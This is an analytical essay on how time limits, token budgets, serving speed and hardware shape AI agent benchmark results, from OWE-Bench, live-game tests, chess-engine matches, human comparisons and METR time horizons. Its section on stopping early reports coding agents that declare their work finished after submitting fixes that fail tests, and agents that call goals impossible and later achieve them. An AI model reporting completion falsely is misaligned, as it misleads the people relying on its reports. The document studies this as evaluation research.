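| 1/8 | 22.1 | 14.4 | 27.6 | 26.6 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 1/4 | 34.1 | 21.4 | 32.3 | 32.1 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| 1/2 | 43.5 | 31.6 | 38.6 | 37.2 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| Full | 54.6 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 41.2 | 11.8 | 12.4 |

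Every model scored higher with more time, but the ranking changed. At an eighth of the limit, typically about an hour, both GPT models were ahead of both Claude models. At the full limit, Fable 5.2 led Astra by 10 points and Opus 5.5 had caught up with the GPT models, so an evaluator who tested only at one hour would have picked the wrong model for a day's work. The last doubling of the limit added 11.1 points for Fable 5.2 and 10.0 for Opus 5.5, compared with 5.6 for Astra and 4.0 for Sol.

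The models also differed in how much of the limit they used:

| Model | Time used at 1/128 | At 1/8 | At full limit | Runs stopped by the limit at 1/128 | At 1/8 | At 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 88% | 85% | 86% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 106% | 100% | 95% | 90% | 27% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60% | 70% | 75% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 106% | 100% | 95% | 75% | 18% | 5% |
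| GLM-5.3 | 103% | 86% | 74% | 62% | 9% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92% | 74% | 56% | 21% | 2% | 0% |

The GPT models worked right up to the limit, while the Claude models stopped on their own after a roughly constant share of the allotted time, whether they had minutes or hours. Some figures exceed 100% because the software checks the clock only between turns.

At the shortest time limit, Astra ran out of time in 90% of its runs but still had the highest score. OWE-Bench grades whatever is in place when time runs out and gives credit for partial improvement. On a test that gives no credit for unfinished work, running out of time so often could greatly lower Astra's score.

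Stopping early explains little of the Claude models' weakness at short limits. Opus 5.5 left 40% of the shortest limit unused, so using all of it would have given it two-thirds more working time. But doubling a limit that short added only 1.9 points, and Opus was 5.8 points behind Astra. How the agents spent their time probably matters more. At the shorter limits, the typical GPT run spent 93% to 99% of its time in calls to the model, compared with 32% to 73% for the Claude models. The Claude models spent more time waiting for commands to finish, while the GPT models more often ran a command in the background and kept working.

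Fable 5.2's lead at the full limit also depends on comparing the models by time rather than by tokens. Fable 5.2 used 211 million tokens per attempt, including input, while Astra used 89 million. Astra had the higher score at every token count its runs reached.

### The limit an agent is told

In those runs, the limit stated in the instructions and the limit enforced by the software changed together. To isolate the effect of the stated limit, Cole and colleagues looked at cases where no run reached the enforced limit. In one such case, aircraft design, Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher when told it had eight hours than when told it had four (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 20.7).

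Of the 48 runs with an eight-hour limit, 38 finished within four hours. The other ten would have had to average about 95% to account for the whole difference between the eight-hour and four-hour scores, but the average for all 48 was about 41%. The four-hour score therefore understates what Opus can do in four hours.

The agent's records show that Opus worked longer when the stated limit was longer. The task allows twelve test flights, and Opus used all twelve in every run. It typically made the last flight after 51 minutes with a four-hour limit and after 79 minutes with an eight-hour limit. It usually submitted its design 15 to 20 minutes later, often with hours to spare. In one run it wrote, "I have about three hours left but no flight tests remaining". Since it made the same number of flights under both limits, the higher score must have come from what it did between and after them.

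With a limit of sixteen hours instead of eight, Opus spaced its flights about four times as far apart, worked for 8.9 hours instead of 2.5 and gained another 10.8 points. This comparison is less reliable because the eight-hour runs took place three days earlier and the interval is wide, from 2.1 to 19.3 points. On storm surge forecasting, raising the limit from four hours to eight added 7.1 points, and the two sets of runs took place at the same time. Here too, every run ended before its limit, and 40 of the 48 runs with the eight-hour limit took no more than four hours.

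Opus followed a different rule on the four other tasks whose records Cole and colleagues examined. It read the deadline in its first or second step and stopped once it had too little time for another change and a full check. But when the limit was halved, it still used nearly the same share of the time allowed.

GLM-5.3 did not respond to the stated limit on the aircraft task. It worked for 1.57 hours when told it had eight hours and 1.61 hours when told it had sixteen, and its scores were almost identical. A single Opus run that ends after an hour with three hours left looks much like a GLM-5.3 run that ends early. We can tell that Opus was planning around the deadline and GLM-5.3 was not only by comparing runs with different limits.

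The result for GLM-5.3 comes from one task, with 24 runs at each time limit. The model's average raw score was about 0.15, below the starting design's 0.227, so it may have had no good way to use more time. It might respond to a deadline on a task it was better at.

An agent can plan around a deadline only if it can keep track of time. In the negotiations in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), agents nearly always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns. When the limit was in real time, they often did much better if the software showed the time remaining at every turn than if it stated the deadline once. But *AgentTime* (2026), which tests whether agents work for as long as a user asks, notes that agents keep failing at such tasks even with timestamps.

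### One full-length run against two half-length ones

Two half-length runs might beat one full-length run if an agent can tell which of its results is better. Cole and colleagues tested this with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on five tasks, submitting whichever half-length result scored better on the practice cases that the agents could see. They repeated the comparison 48 times for each model on each task, for 1,440 runs in all. The raw scores below are averages of the two models, on a scale where 1 is the estimated ceiling.

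| Task | One full-length run | Better of two half-length runs | Lost by halving the time | Won back by choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a small language model | 0.533 | 0.406 | 0.178 | 0.051 |
| Designing concrete buildings | 0.438 | 0.368 | 0.098 | 0.028 |
| Designing an aircraft | 0.630 | 0.568 | 0.109 | 0.047 |
| Filling gaps in satellite images | 0.360 | 0.355 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| Arranging a program in memory | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.055 | 0.053 |

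The single long run did clearly better on three tasks and tied on two, with an average lead of 5.7 points on the normalized scale. Both methods used about the same total time.

With a large enough total budget, ten short runs overtook one long run on all five of UK AISI's benchmarks. On OWE-Bench, two half-length runs did worse than one full-length run. UK AISI's grader could identify any successful run, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because the half-length runs on OWE-Bench would still have scored 3.4 points lower if the hidden grader had been used to choose between them. A more likely reason is that most of UK AISI's tasks are either solved or not, while engineering work can keep improving. Cole and colleagues also tried only two runs at half the time, so their result doesn't rule out a gain from many more attempts.

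The shorter limit also did not make the agents more efficient on the building and memory tasks, where Cole and colleagues could check. A half-length run ended with about the same score that a full-length run had reached at its halfway point. Extra time also helped less as the full-length runs went on, with scores rising by about 9 points in the second quarter and about 2 in the last.

### Stopping with time to spare

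Some agents stop before doing much of the task. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research task on which qwen3.7-max stopped after about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis, run no experiments and reported that it was ready for the next instruction. The run scored zero. A longer time limit would not have helped, but an instruction to carry out every stage without waiting might have.

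Other agents stop after wrongly declaring that they have finished. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) ran a small coding model, Gemma 4 E4B, thousands of times on reported software faults. In 97% of the runs that left the fault unsolved, the agent declared its work finished, usually after submitting a fix that failed the tests. Models vary in how soon this happens. Among runs that wrongly ended with "done" on the physical tasks in *WorldLeague* (2026), the median Gemini run had used 19% of its budget, compared with about 94% to 96% for Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol.

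The scaffold can affect how much of a budget an agent uses. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), a standard agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro (since superseded) correctly answered at most 30.7% of a set of web-search questions and gained nothing from budgets above 30 tool calls. With a scaffold that tracked the budget, accuracy rose from 29.8% with a budget of 3 calls to 37.4% with 200.

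Agents can also persist for too long. In the puzzle runs described in *BAGEN* (2026), models that went on to fail still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of their budget. *Termination Lag* (2026) finds that coding agents often reach a correct repair early but keep working. It cites Kim and colleagues, who showed that later edits can destroy a correct repair. An instruction never to stop early could therefore lower some scores.

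The best evidence that agents may stop too soon comes from *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026), a study of software-security tasks. It allowed two open-weight models up to 2,000 turns per run, but the agents ended over 90% of the runs themselves with turns left. When the software prompted them to continue and summarised long conversations, the average number of goals achieved, out of 16 per task, rose from 3.1 to 4.9 for one model and from 3.0 to 5.4 for the other. The gains became much smaller as the runs went on.

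In some of these runs, an agent recorded in its notes that a goal was impossible and later achieved it. This happened in 10.6% of the cases examined for one model and 13.7% for the other. An agent's statement that something can't be done is therefore not proof that it can't, even when the agent has worked on the problem for a long time.

Success rates were about twice as high, at 21.8% and 28.7%, when the notes contained no such judgment. The judgment may not have caused the failures, because the two groups differ in other ways. A run that has started badly may be both more likely to produce the judgment and less likely to succeed. Kang and colleagues say the difference may reflect how hard the task is or how much progress the agent had already made.

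The way successes were counted also favours the runs without a judgment. A success at any time counted for those runs, while only a success *after* the judgment counted for the others, because an agent doesn't call a goal impossible once it has achieved it.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 20 of 200 runs succeed in the first half of their time. In 90 of the remaining 180, chosen at random, the agent writes "impossible" in its notes. Each unfinished run then has a 10% chance of success in the second half, with or without the note. Nine of the 90 runs with the note succeed, or 10%. The 110 runs without it include the 20 early successes and nine later ones, so 29 succeed, or 26%. The note therefore appears to cut the success rate by more than half.

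A better test would be to copy a run partway through, add the judgment to the notes of some copies at random, and let all of them continue. Kang and colleagues had one model record such judgments as unproven, and its results improved a little. That supports recording them this way, but it doesn't show how much of the original difference came from the judgments.

### Converting time into tokens

When a model only writes text, a longer time limit is equivalent to a larger token budget. *Timely Machine* (2026) points out that this stops being true once the agent uses tools. If step $i$ takes $t_{\text{gen}}^{(i)}$ seconds of generation and $t_{\text{tool}}^{(i)}$ seconds of waiting for a tool, the whole run takes

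$$t_{\text{all}} = \sum_i \left(t_{\text{gen}}^{(i)} + t_{\text{tool}}^{(i)}\right)$$

Suppose a server produces $v$ tokens a second and the limit is $T$ seconds, of which the agent spends $W$ waiting. It can then write at most $v(T-W)$ tokens. For a limit of one hour:

| Serving speed | No waiting | Half the hour spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens a second | 180,000 tokens | 90,000 tokens |
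| 150 tokens a second | 540,000 tokens | 270,000 tokens |

One agent can therefore produce six times as many output tokens as another in the same hour. Larger token budgets can raise scores substantially, so a model might score higher simply because its provider bought faster servers. These figures are upper limits, since the server has to process the prompt before it generates any output.

Nguyen measured serving speeds for three Gemma models, one after another, on the same type of machine with four graphics processors. With a single request at a time, the largest, with 31 billion parameters, produced 38.1 tokens a second, and the smallest, E4B, produced 105.8. Speed also fell when the machine handled several requests at once. The largest model produced 31.2 tokens a second per request with four requests and 18.2 with sixteen. In an hour of uninterrupted writing on the same hardware, it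 would produce about 137,000 tokens for a single request, but only about 66,000 for each of sixteen simultaneous requests.

In one configuration, the large model had eight minutes per task, enough to write at most about 17,000 tokens if it spent no time on tools or reading. Across the runs Nguyen reports, time limits ended 12.6% of the large model's runs and 0.3% of the small one's. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because the two groups of runs used different tasks and machines, and the small model tended to stop quickly with a wrong repair.

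On 26 tasks that both models attempted, the large model solved 38.5% of its runs and the small one 12.8%, so the small model was not the better choice even though it rarely ran out of time. A longer limit might well have raised the large model's score, but Nguyen concludes that more time would have changed almost nothing for the small one.

A change to the prompt can also bring an agent closer to its time limit. When Nguyen removed E4B's earlier reasoning from its requests, the average run lengthened from 78 to 137 seconds, and the share of runs that ended unsolved at a five-minute limit rose from 1.8% to 11.5%. The success rate fell by 2.1 points, which could easily be chance, or by 1.3 points excluding the runs that reached the limit. The scaffold that discards reasoning may therefore have looked somewhat worse than it would have under a token limit.

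### Memory, hardware and faults

An agent runs its commands on a computer, usually inside a container, which is an isolated environment for one run. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic varied the memory and processing power available while keeping the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same. The success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was 6 percentage points higher with no cap on these resources than with the strictest one, and failures caused by the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

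The strictest setting killed a container if it exceeded the task's recommended resources even for a moment. Allowing three times as much cut infrastructure failures to 2.1% but didn't measurably change the success rate, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap cut these failures by another 1.6 points, while success rose by almost 4 points. More than half of that gain must therefore have come from something other than fewer crashes.

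Anthropic found that extra memory let agents use methods that would otherwise have failed. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of standard packages. With little memory, the container failed during installation, before the agent had written any of its solution. Other models wrote the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needed far less memory. A strict memory limit therefore favours models that happen to start with a method that uses less memory, much as a short deadline favours models that work quickly.

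The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a test of repairs to existing software. Five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points across 227 problems, with ten runs of each. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that scores from a single run of SWE-Bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they chose. An evaluator who ran the test once with each amount of memory could easily miss a difference of 1.54 points, or find one in the wrong direction. Anthropic recommends treating leaderboard differences below 3 points with scepticism until the evaluators have matched and documented their set-ups.

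Network conditions are harder to hold fixed. Anthropic noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because its model servers responded more slowly when they were busy, but it hasn't measured this formally. A company can reserve servers for its own tests, while an outside evaluator usually has to share them with other customers. Running the test at different times on several days helps average out the difference.

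Faults can also remove runs from a test. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. A model's score on the full set could vary by 4.6 percentage points, depending on how many of the missing 23 it would have solved. When an outage stopped 49 of the storm-surge runs on OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues reran the whole block, following a rule they had written before seeing any scores. Replacing only the runs that looked bad would have biased the comparison.

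## When is speed part of the capability being claimed?

Speed is part of the capability when finishing late means failing the task. A self-driving car must brake in time to avoid a collision. An OWE-Bench agent also has a deadline, but an aircraft design finished an hour late would be just as good.

Speed is part of the claimed capability when a slower success wouldn't serve the purpose named in the claim. In that case, a model that succeeds only with more time than the limit allows can't do what the claim says. If a slower success would still serve that purpose, the evaluator chose the limit for practical reasons, such as saving money or meeting a deadline, and running out of time shows only that the model didn't finish the task within that limit.

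Whether speed is part of the capability depends more on the purpose than on the activity. A firm checking last year's books can wait a day for a model to find a duplicated invoice, but a firm that will pay all its invoices at five o'clock today needs the answer before then to stop the payment. A proof is normally worth as much a few days later, minus the cost of the extra computing, except in a mathematics contest, where time is limited.

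Many tasks lie between these extremes because an answer loses value gradually as it is delayed. A two-second pause on a phone call is awkward, and after twenty seconds the caller may hang up. A trader who reacts late may still make the trade, but at a worse price. For such tasks, an evaluator should report how good the answers were and when they arrived, since a single cut-off would hide the difference between an answer that is slightly late and one that is too late to be useful.

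### Agents in a world that doesn't wait

Most tests of agents pause the environment while the model thinks. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes on 50 tasks, 30 on simulated websites and 20 in games. One task is to win a live auction without bidding over $3,600, and another is to steer a moving snake towards apples. The agent receives a screenshot at most once a second.

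Six of the tested models ran under three different clocks. The paused clock stops while the model works. The wall clock runs in real time, so the delay depends on the servers as well as the model. The token clock advances the simulated world by one second for every 64 tokens the model writes, however fast the servers are. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks on the paused clock, 30% on the token clock and 14% on the wall clock. Gemini 3.8 Flash also completed 70% on the paused clock, but 34% on the token clock and 24% on the wall clock.

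Faster servers would recover only part of the loss, because even at a steady 64 tokens a second, Opus 5 lost 40 of its 70 points by writing too much before acting. The token clock is also biased, because it doesn't account for larger models usually writing each token more slowly. It is therefore useful for studying how a model uses its tokens, but not for predicting what a user will see.

More reasoning helped all six models when the clock was paused. On the token clock, switching from low to high effort raised Kimi-K3 from 24% to 36% but lowered Opus 5 from 44% to 30%. An evaluator who used a paused test to choose the effort setting would have picked the worse one for Opus 5 on the token clock.

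The same reversal appears in *Gaia2* (2026), which tests agents on a simulated phone. Some of its tasks depend on timing, such as asking colleagues who will order a cab and ordering one if nobody has replied after three minutes. GPT-5, a model from August 2025, got steadily better at long sequences of ordinary actions as its reasoning effort increased, and steadily worse at the timed tasks:

| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Ordinary actions | Timed tasks |
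|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-5's score on the timed tasks at high effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4% when the software ignored the time it took to respond. The 0.0% score is the right one for someone who wants to use GPT-5 this way on a real phone, but it is weak evidence that GPT-5 doesn't understand instructions about time. Even without the delay, GPT-5 failed about two-thirds of these tasks, so slowness wasn't its only problem.

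Agents on the websites and games also failed for reasons other than slowness. Tang and colleagues had an AI judge sort 2,326 failed live runs by their main cause, and it attributed 41% to problems with timing. In one of these, a board game with ten seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 12.5 seconds rechecking coordinates and lost its turn. Most of the other runs failed for reasons such as clicking the wrong thing or stopping before the end. A paused run of the same task helps separate these causes, because an agent that fails there too would probably still fail if it were faster.

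### Does a faster, weaker model win?

A slower, stronger model can lose badly to a faster one. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1 Sol with Jev, a "decision model" that scores a list of allowed actions instead of writing text. The comparison used six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris, and scored progress towards a target from 0 to 100. While a model is choosing, its last command continues, so Mario, for example, keeps running towards an enemy.

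GPT-6.1 Sol did better than Jev in five of the six games when they were paused, but when they were running it averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response, compared with half a second for Jev. It was set to medium reasoning effort, and might have done better with less reasoning.

That is an extreme difference in speed. When a smaller and a larger model of the same family are compared, the results are more mixed. The table includes two such pairs from Pan and colleagues' games and two from *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested Qwen2.5 models on simulated trading and the fighting game Street Fighter. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

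| Test | Smaller model | Larger model | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six games, StartLux | 4B, 0.28 s: 12.22 | 27B, 0.82 s: 16.62 | Larger |
| Six games, Clef | 9B, 0.31 s: 7.66 | 27B, 0.65 s: 16.34 | Larger |
| Trading, daily return | 7B, 0.39 s: −12.94% | 14B, 0.80 s: +23.14% | Larger |
| Street Fighter, rating | 3B, 0.22 s: 2.19 | 7B, 0.39 s: −0.44 | Smaller |

The larger model won three of the four comparisons despite taking about two or three times as long to respond. The smaller one won in Street Fighter, but an even smaller and faster model, with 1.5 billion parameters and a response time of 0.14 seconds, did worse than both. A character's move takes about 0.2 seconds to complete, so responding faster than that gains nothing, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose its moves badly.

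Speed can even do harm if the decisions are poor. In the trading simulation, a slower version of the 7-billion-parameter model, which stored its parameters at higher precision, lost 3.28%, while the faster version lost 12.94%. The best result, a gain of 26.52%, came from speeding up the 14-billion-parameter model slightly by storing a fifth of its layers at very low precision. That model stopped working when the researchers lowered the precision of 60% of its layers.

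These returns come from one day's prices for two stocks and an assumed rule for how quickly a price gets worse with delay. If the opportunities had disappeared faster, the smaller model might have won. The returns are also weak evidence of how models would perform in high-frequency trading as firms practise it. According to the survey *Agentic Trading* (2026), such decisions take microseconds, so a model that needs 0.7 seconds can't do that job, however accurate it is.

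The results make sense if each task has a deadline after which a response is no longer useful. If two models both meet it, the one that chooses better actions tends to win. If only one does, it can win even with quite poor choices. Pan and colleagues' larger decision models were slower than the small ones but still responded in under a second, while GPT-6.1 Sol took 19 seconds, which was far too long for any of the six games.

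The most lopsided comparison comes from *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (2026). A model with 1.3 million parameters survived for an average of 33 steps in the shooting game Doom, while Nemotron, with 120 billion, survived for 14. The small model responded in 29 milliseconds, but it had also been trained specifically to play Doom. GPT-4o-mini took 620 milliseconds to respond and survived almost as long, at 30 steps, but it only dodged and never killed an enemy.

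### Learning to act in time

An agent may be slow because it was trained without time pressure. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained several copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B, to play Snake and Frogger. One copy trained in games that paused until it made its move. When tested in games that moved on after every 50 tokens, that copy earned at least 97% less reward than it did at a slower pace.

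Their own method let the games run during training, showed the model each new state while it was still reasoning, and gradually raised the time pressure. A copy trained this way lost only 18% of its reward at the fastest pace, or 31% on a version of the game it hadn't trained on. They also added the three changes one at a time on Snake. At the fastest pace, letting the game run during training raised the score from 0.02 to 0.55, adding updates during reasoning raised it to 0.60, and gradually increasing the time pressure raised it to 0.85.

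All these copies have the same number of parameters and write at the same speed, so neither the hardware nor the model's size explains the 0.02. May and colleagues' agents also did badly when their scaffold differed from the one used in training. But the live training ran for 640 steps on the games themselves, enough to have taught the model new skills, so the result doesn't show that the first copy could already play live Snake.

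Another approach is to let a slow model and a fast one work together. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, ran two DeepSeek models in parallel on three games. R1 planned at length while V3 read R1's unfinished reasoning and chose each move in time. When they increased the pace from one game step per 32,000 tokens to one per 4,000, R1's score on its own fell from 0.92 to 0.05 out of 1, while the pair's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. V3 alone coped with the faster pace but not with harder games. Its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, while the pair's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

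Pan and colleagues instead used the slow model between games. GPT-6.1 Sol studied Jev's failures, tried out corrections in paused games, and wrote instructions for Jev to follow. This raised Jev's average from 13.51 to 24.19, without any help from GPT-6.1 Sol during play. As with the other prompts that supply a method, the higher score is a result for Jev with those instructions. The improvement also shows that a model far too slow to play can have knowledge useful for playing.

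### Chess clocks and the AlphaZero match

Chess players have long treated the time limit as part of the game. A player who runs out of time normally loses, even with a winning position. The international federation, FIDE, keeps separate ratings for standard, rapid and blitz chess, and in blitz each player has ten minutes or less for the whole game. A claim about how well someone plays is therefore incomplete without the time limit, because a brilliant player of postal chess, who has days for each move, may be ordinary at blitz.

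In December 2017, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported that their program AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Both programs had a fixed one minute per move. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's creators, objected that programmers had put a lot of work into making Stockfish recognise critical positions and spend extra time on them, and that the fixed time made this work useless. He also objected that the version of Stockfish used was a year old and had too little memory for its number of processor threads.

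Giving the two programs equal time didn't give them equal computing power either. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips and examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish ran on ordinary processors and examined about 70 million. Whether that favoured AlphaZero depends on whether one compares positions examined, the cost of the machines or the time on the clock.

DeepMind's full paper, published in *Science* a year later, answered much of the criticism. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and could divide the time freely between moves. Stockfish also had much more memory than before. AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000 and lost six. In further matches, it still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time.

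Romstad had predicted more draws under normal conditions, and the share of draws rose from 72% to 84%. Counting a draw as half a point, AlphaZero's score fell from 64% to about 57%. The original conditions had probably exaggerated its lead, though too many things changed between the matches to say how much of this was due to the time limit. The dispute was still worthwhile, because only the second match could establish that AlphaZero was the stronger program under normal conditions too.

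### Fair comparisons with people

Chaz Firestone, a cognitive scientist, argues more generally in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that when a person and a machine behave differently, researchers should first check whether both faced the same constraints. The difference may come from the test rather than from what either can do. He recommends limiting machines like humans, limiting humans like machines, and giving each a version of the task that suits it. For example, image classifiers that mistake patterned noise for an armadillo have to choose from a fixed list of labels. In experiments by Zhou and Firestone, people given such labels to choose from could often guess which one the machine had picked.

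Lampinen's study of nested sentences applies similar reasoning to instructions and practice. Millière and Rathkopf explain that people in the original experiment, by Lakretz and colleagues, received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw only the test sentences. Once Lampinen added examples to the models' prompt, they no longer did worse than people, so the original gap was not good evidence that models are worse at handling such sentences.

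Comparisons in which people do worse need the same care. Tang and colleagues also tested 27 people on their live tasks. People succeeded in 72.0% of attempts at the games, compared with 31.7% for the best agent. On the web tasks, people succeeded in only 7.3% of attempts, compared with 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules. If so, a few practice rounds might raise the 7.3% considerably. The agents also received a list of clickable elements, so they didn't have to find the buttons, while people could watch the screen continuously and act every 0.87 seconds on average.

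How far to equalise conditions depends on the claim. A test of whether people and models understand auctions equally well should give both time to learn the rules. But if the claim is about which would win a live auction on an unfamiliar website, the test should not compensate for differences in reading speed, because slower readers would get no extra time in a real auction.

Equal time is particularly hard to define because a machine may work faster than a person and can run as many copies at once. Suppose a bookkeeper takes two hours to find an error in a ledger and charges $60, while one run of an AI agent on the same task takes six minutes and costs $2.

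| Meaning of "the same amount of time" | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| Both may work for up to two hours, once | One run, with 114 minutes left over |
| Both may use the full two hours | 20 runs, one after another |
| Both have two hours, and the agent may use 50 copies | 1,000 runs |
| Both may spend the same money | 30 runs |

All of these are defensible. A firm with an urgent problem cares about elapsed time and may be willing to pay for 50 copies. A firm with a tight budget should compare costs. Either way, the extra runs help only if something can pick out the right answer. An evaluator should therefore report the number of copies and the cost as well as the hours.

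### RE-Bench and the Mathematical Olympiad

RE-Bench, published by Wijk and colleagues in 2024, compared AI agents with human experts under several time limits. Its seven tasks come from machine-learning research, such as making a piece of code run faster on a graphics processor. The 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. With a total of two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agents.

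However, Wijk and colleagues calculated the human score at 32 hours by combining separate attempts and taking the best result. It is what one would expect from the best of four experts working eight hours each. The agents' time was also divided among separate runs. The comparison therefore doesn't show what one expert or one agent would achieve in 32 hours of continuous work.

The agents in that study used models from 2024. Newer models seem to make better use of long periods. On OWE-Bench, Claude Fable 5.2 was still gaining from extra time at the full limit, which was typically eight hours. The point at which experts overtake agents on research tasks has probably moved well beyond eight hours since 2024, but OWE-Bench has no human comparison, so finding that point would require a new study that includes people.

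Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two days. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems, which would have earned a silver medal. They solved one within minutes but took up to three days on others, and people had first translated the problems into a formal language. In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a model had solved five of that year's six problems within the contest's time limit, a gold-medal score, working from the problems as written in ordinary language.

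Speed is part of the claimed capability when a slower success would not serve the purpose. By that test, the 2024 systems could prove these theorems but could not have won that medal, since a mathematician who wants a proof would be happy to wait three days, but a contestant has a time limit. The 2025 results support the stronger claim, but "within four and a half hours" means something different for a machine. Google DeepMind's model explored many possible solutions in parallel, which a contestant can't do, and the time limit doesn't restrict how much computing a company can use.

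### Measuring tasks by human time

A claim can also include time by specifying how long the *people* get. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls a system a "t-AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given time $t$ to do the task. A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at things like recognising objects in pictures, and a one-hour AGI at things like exam papers. The definition replaces a yes-or-no question about general intelligence with a scale, but it sets a time only for the experts, so a system that needed a week to beat what they do in an hour could still qualify as a one-hour AGI.

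METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI agents can work on their own, uses a similar scale but measures it on particular tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent several times on each task and fits a curve to its success rate. The curve has the form

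$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent works. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, though METR doesn't publish their exact times because they vary so much with the provider and the set-up. A model with a long horizon may still be much too slow for Snake. The horizon also applies only to the kind of task METR uses. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors reports that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

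The human times depend on conditions too. The professionals are new to each project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new employee or freelancer. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time. METR also leaves out the times of people who failed. If it treated a failed eight-hour attempt as a sign that the task takes more than eight hours, the measured task lengths would increase.

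A model's time horizon also depends on the success rate required. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, the horizon is at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate but about three hours at 80%. The same model could therefore be described as able to do tasks that take people two working days or only those that take a morning, depending on how often it has to succeed.

We can use the curve to see where this leads. If the two horizons are exactly 16 and three hours, the odds of success quadruple each time the task gets 5.3 times shorter:

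| Odds of success | Success rate | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 16 hours |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 3 hours |
| 16 to 1 | 94% | 34 minutes |
| 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 6 minutes |

The last two rows are not measurements. According to the note, the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately, so even the 80% figure isn't fully independent of the 50% one. The note estimates that to measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. Still, the table shows that it would be misleading to read a 16-hour horizon as permission to hand over any shorter task. Some tasks, the note points out, are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

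The first row is uncertain too. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current set has too few long tasks. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, it estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20. The estimates also depend on how the data are analyzed. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

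A model with a 50% success rate may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5's horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who can tell which group a job falls into may be able to rely on GPT-5 completely, or know not to try it.

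How reliable a model must be to support a claim depends partly on whether there is time to try again. If a program can check a proof, a model that succeeds half the time is very useful, because a failed attempt wastes only some computing. In a live auction, the model gets only one attempt. On Tang and colleagues' live tasks, the best average success rate was 44%, but no model succeeded in all three attempts on more than 36% of the tasks.

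## How should an evaluator set token budgets and timeouts?

An evaluator should work out the limits on a run from the claim that the test is meant to support. Each choice depends on earlier ones, so the order matters:

1. Write down the claim.
2. Decide whether time is part of the task.
3. Choose the unit of the limit.
4. Run a pilot with a generous limit.
5. Draw the success curve.
6. Set the limit where the curve is flat, or where the person in the claim would stop paying.
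7. Decide what to tell the model about the limit.
8. Record why each run ended.
9. Report the curve, the limits and the reasons.

### From the claim to a unit

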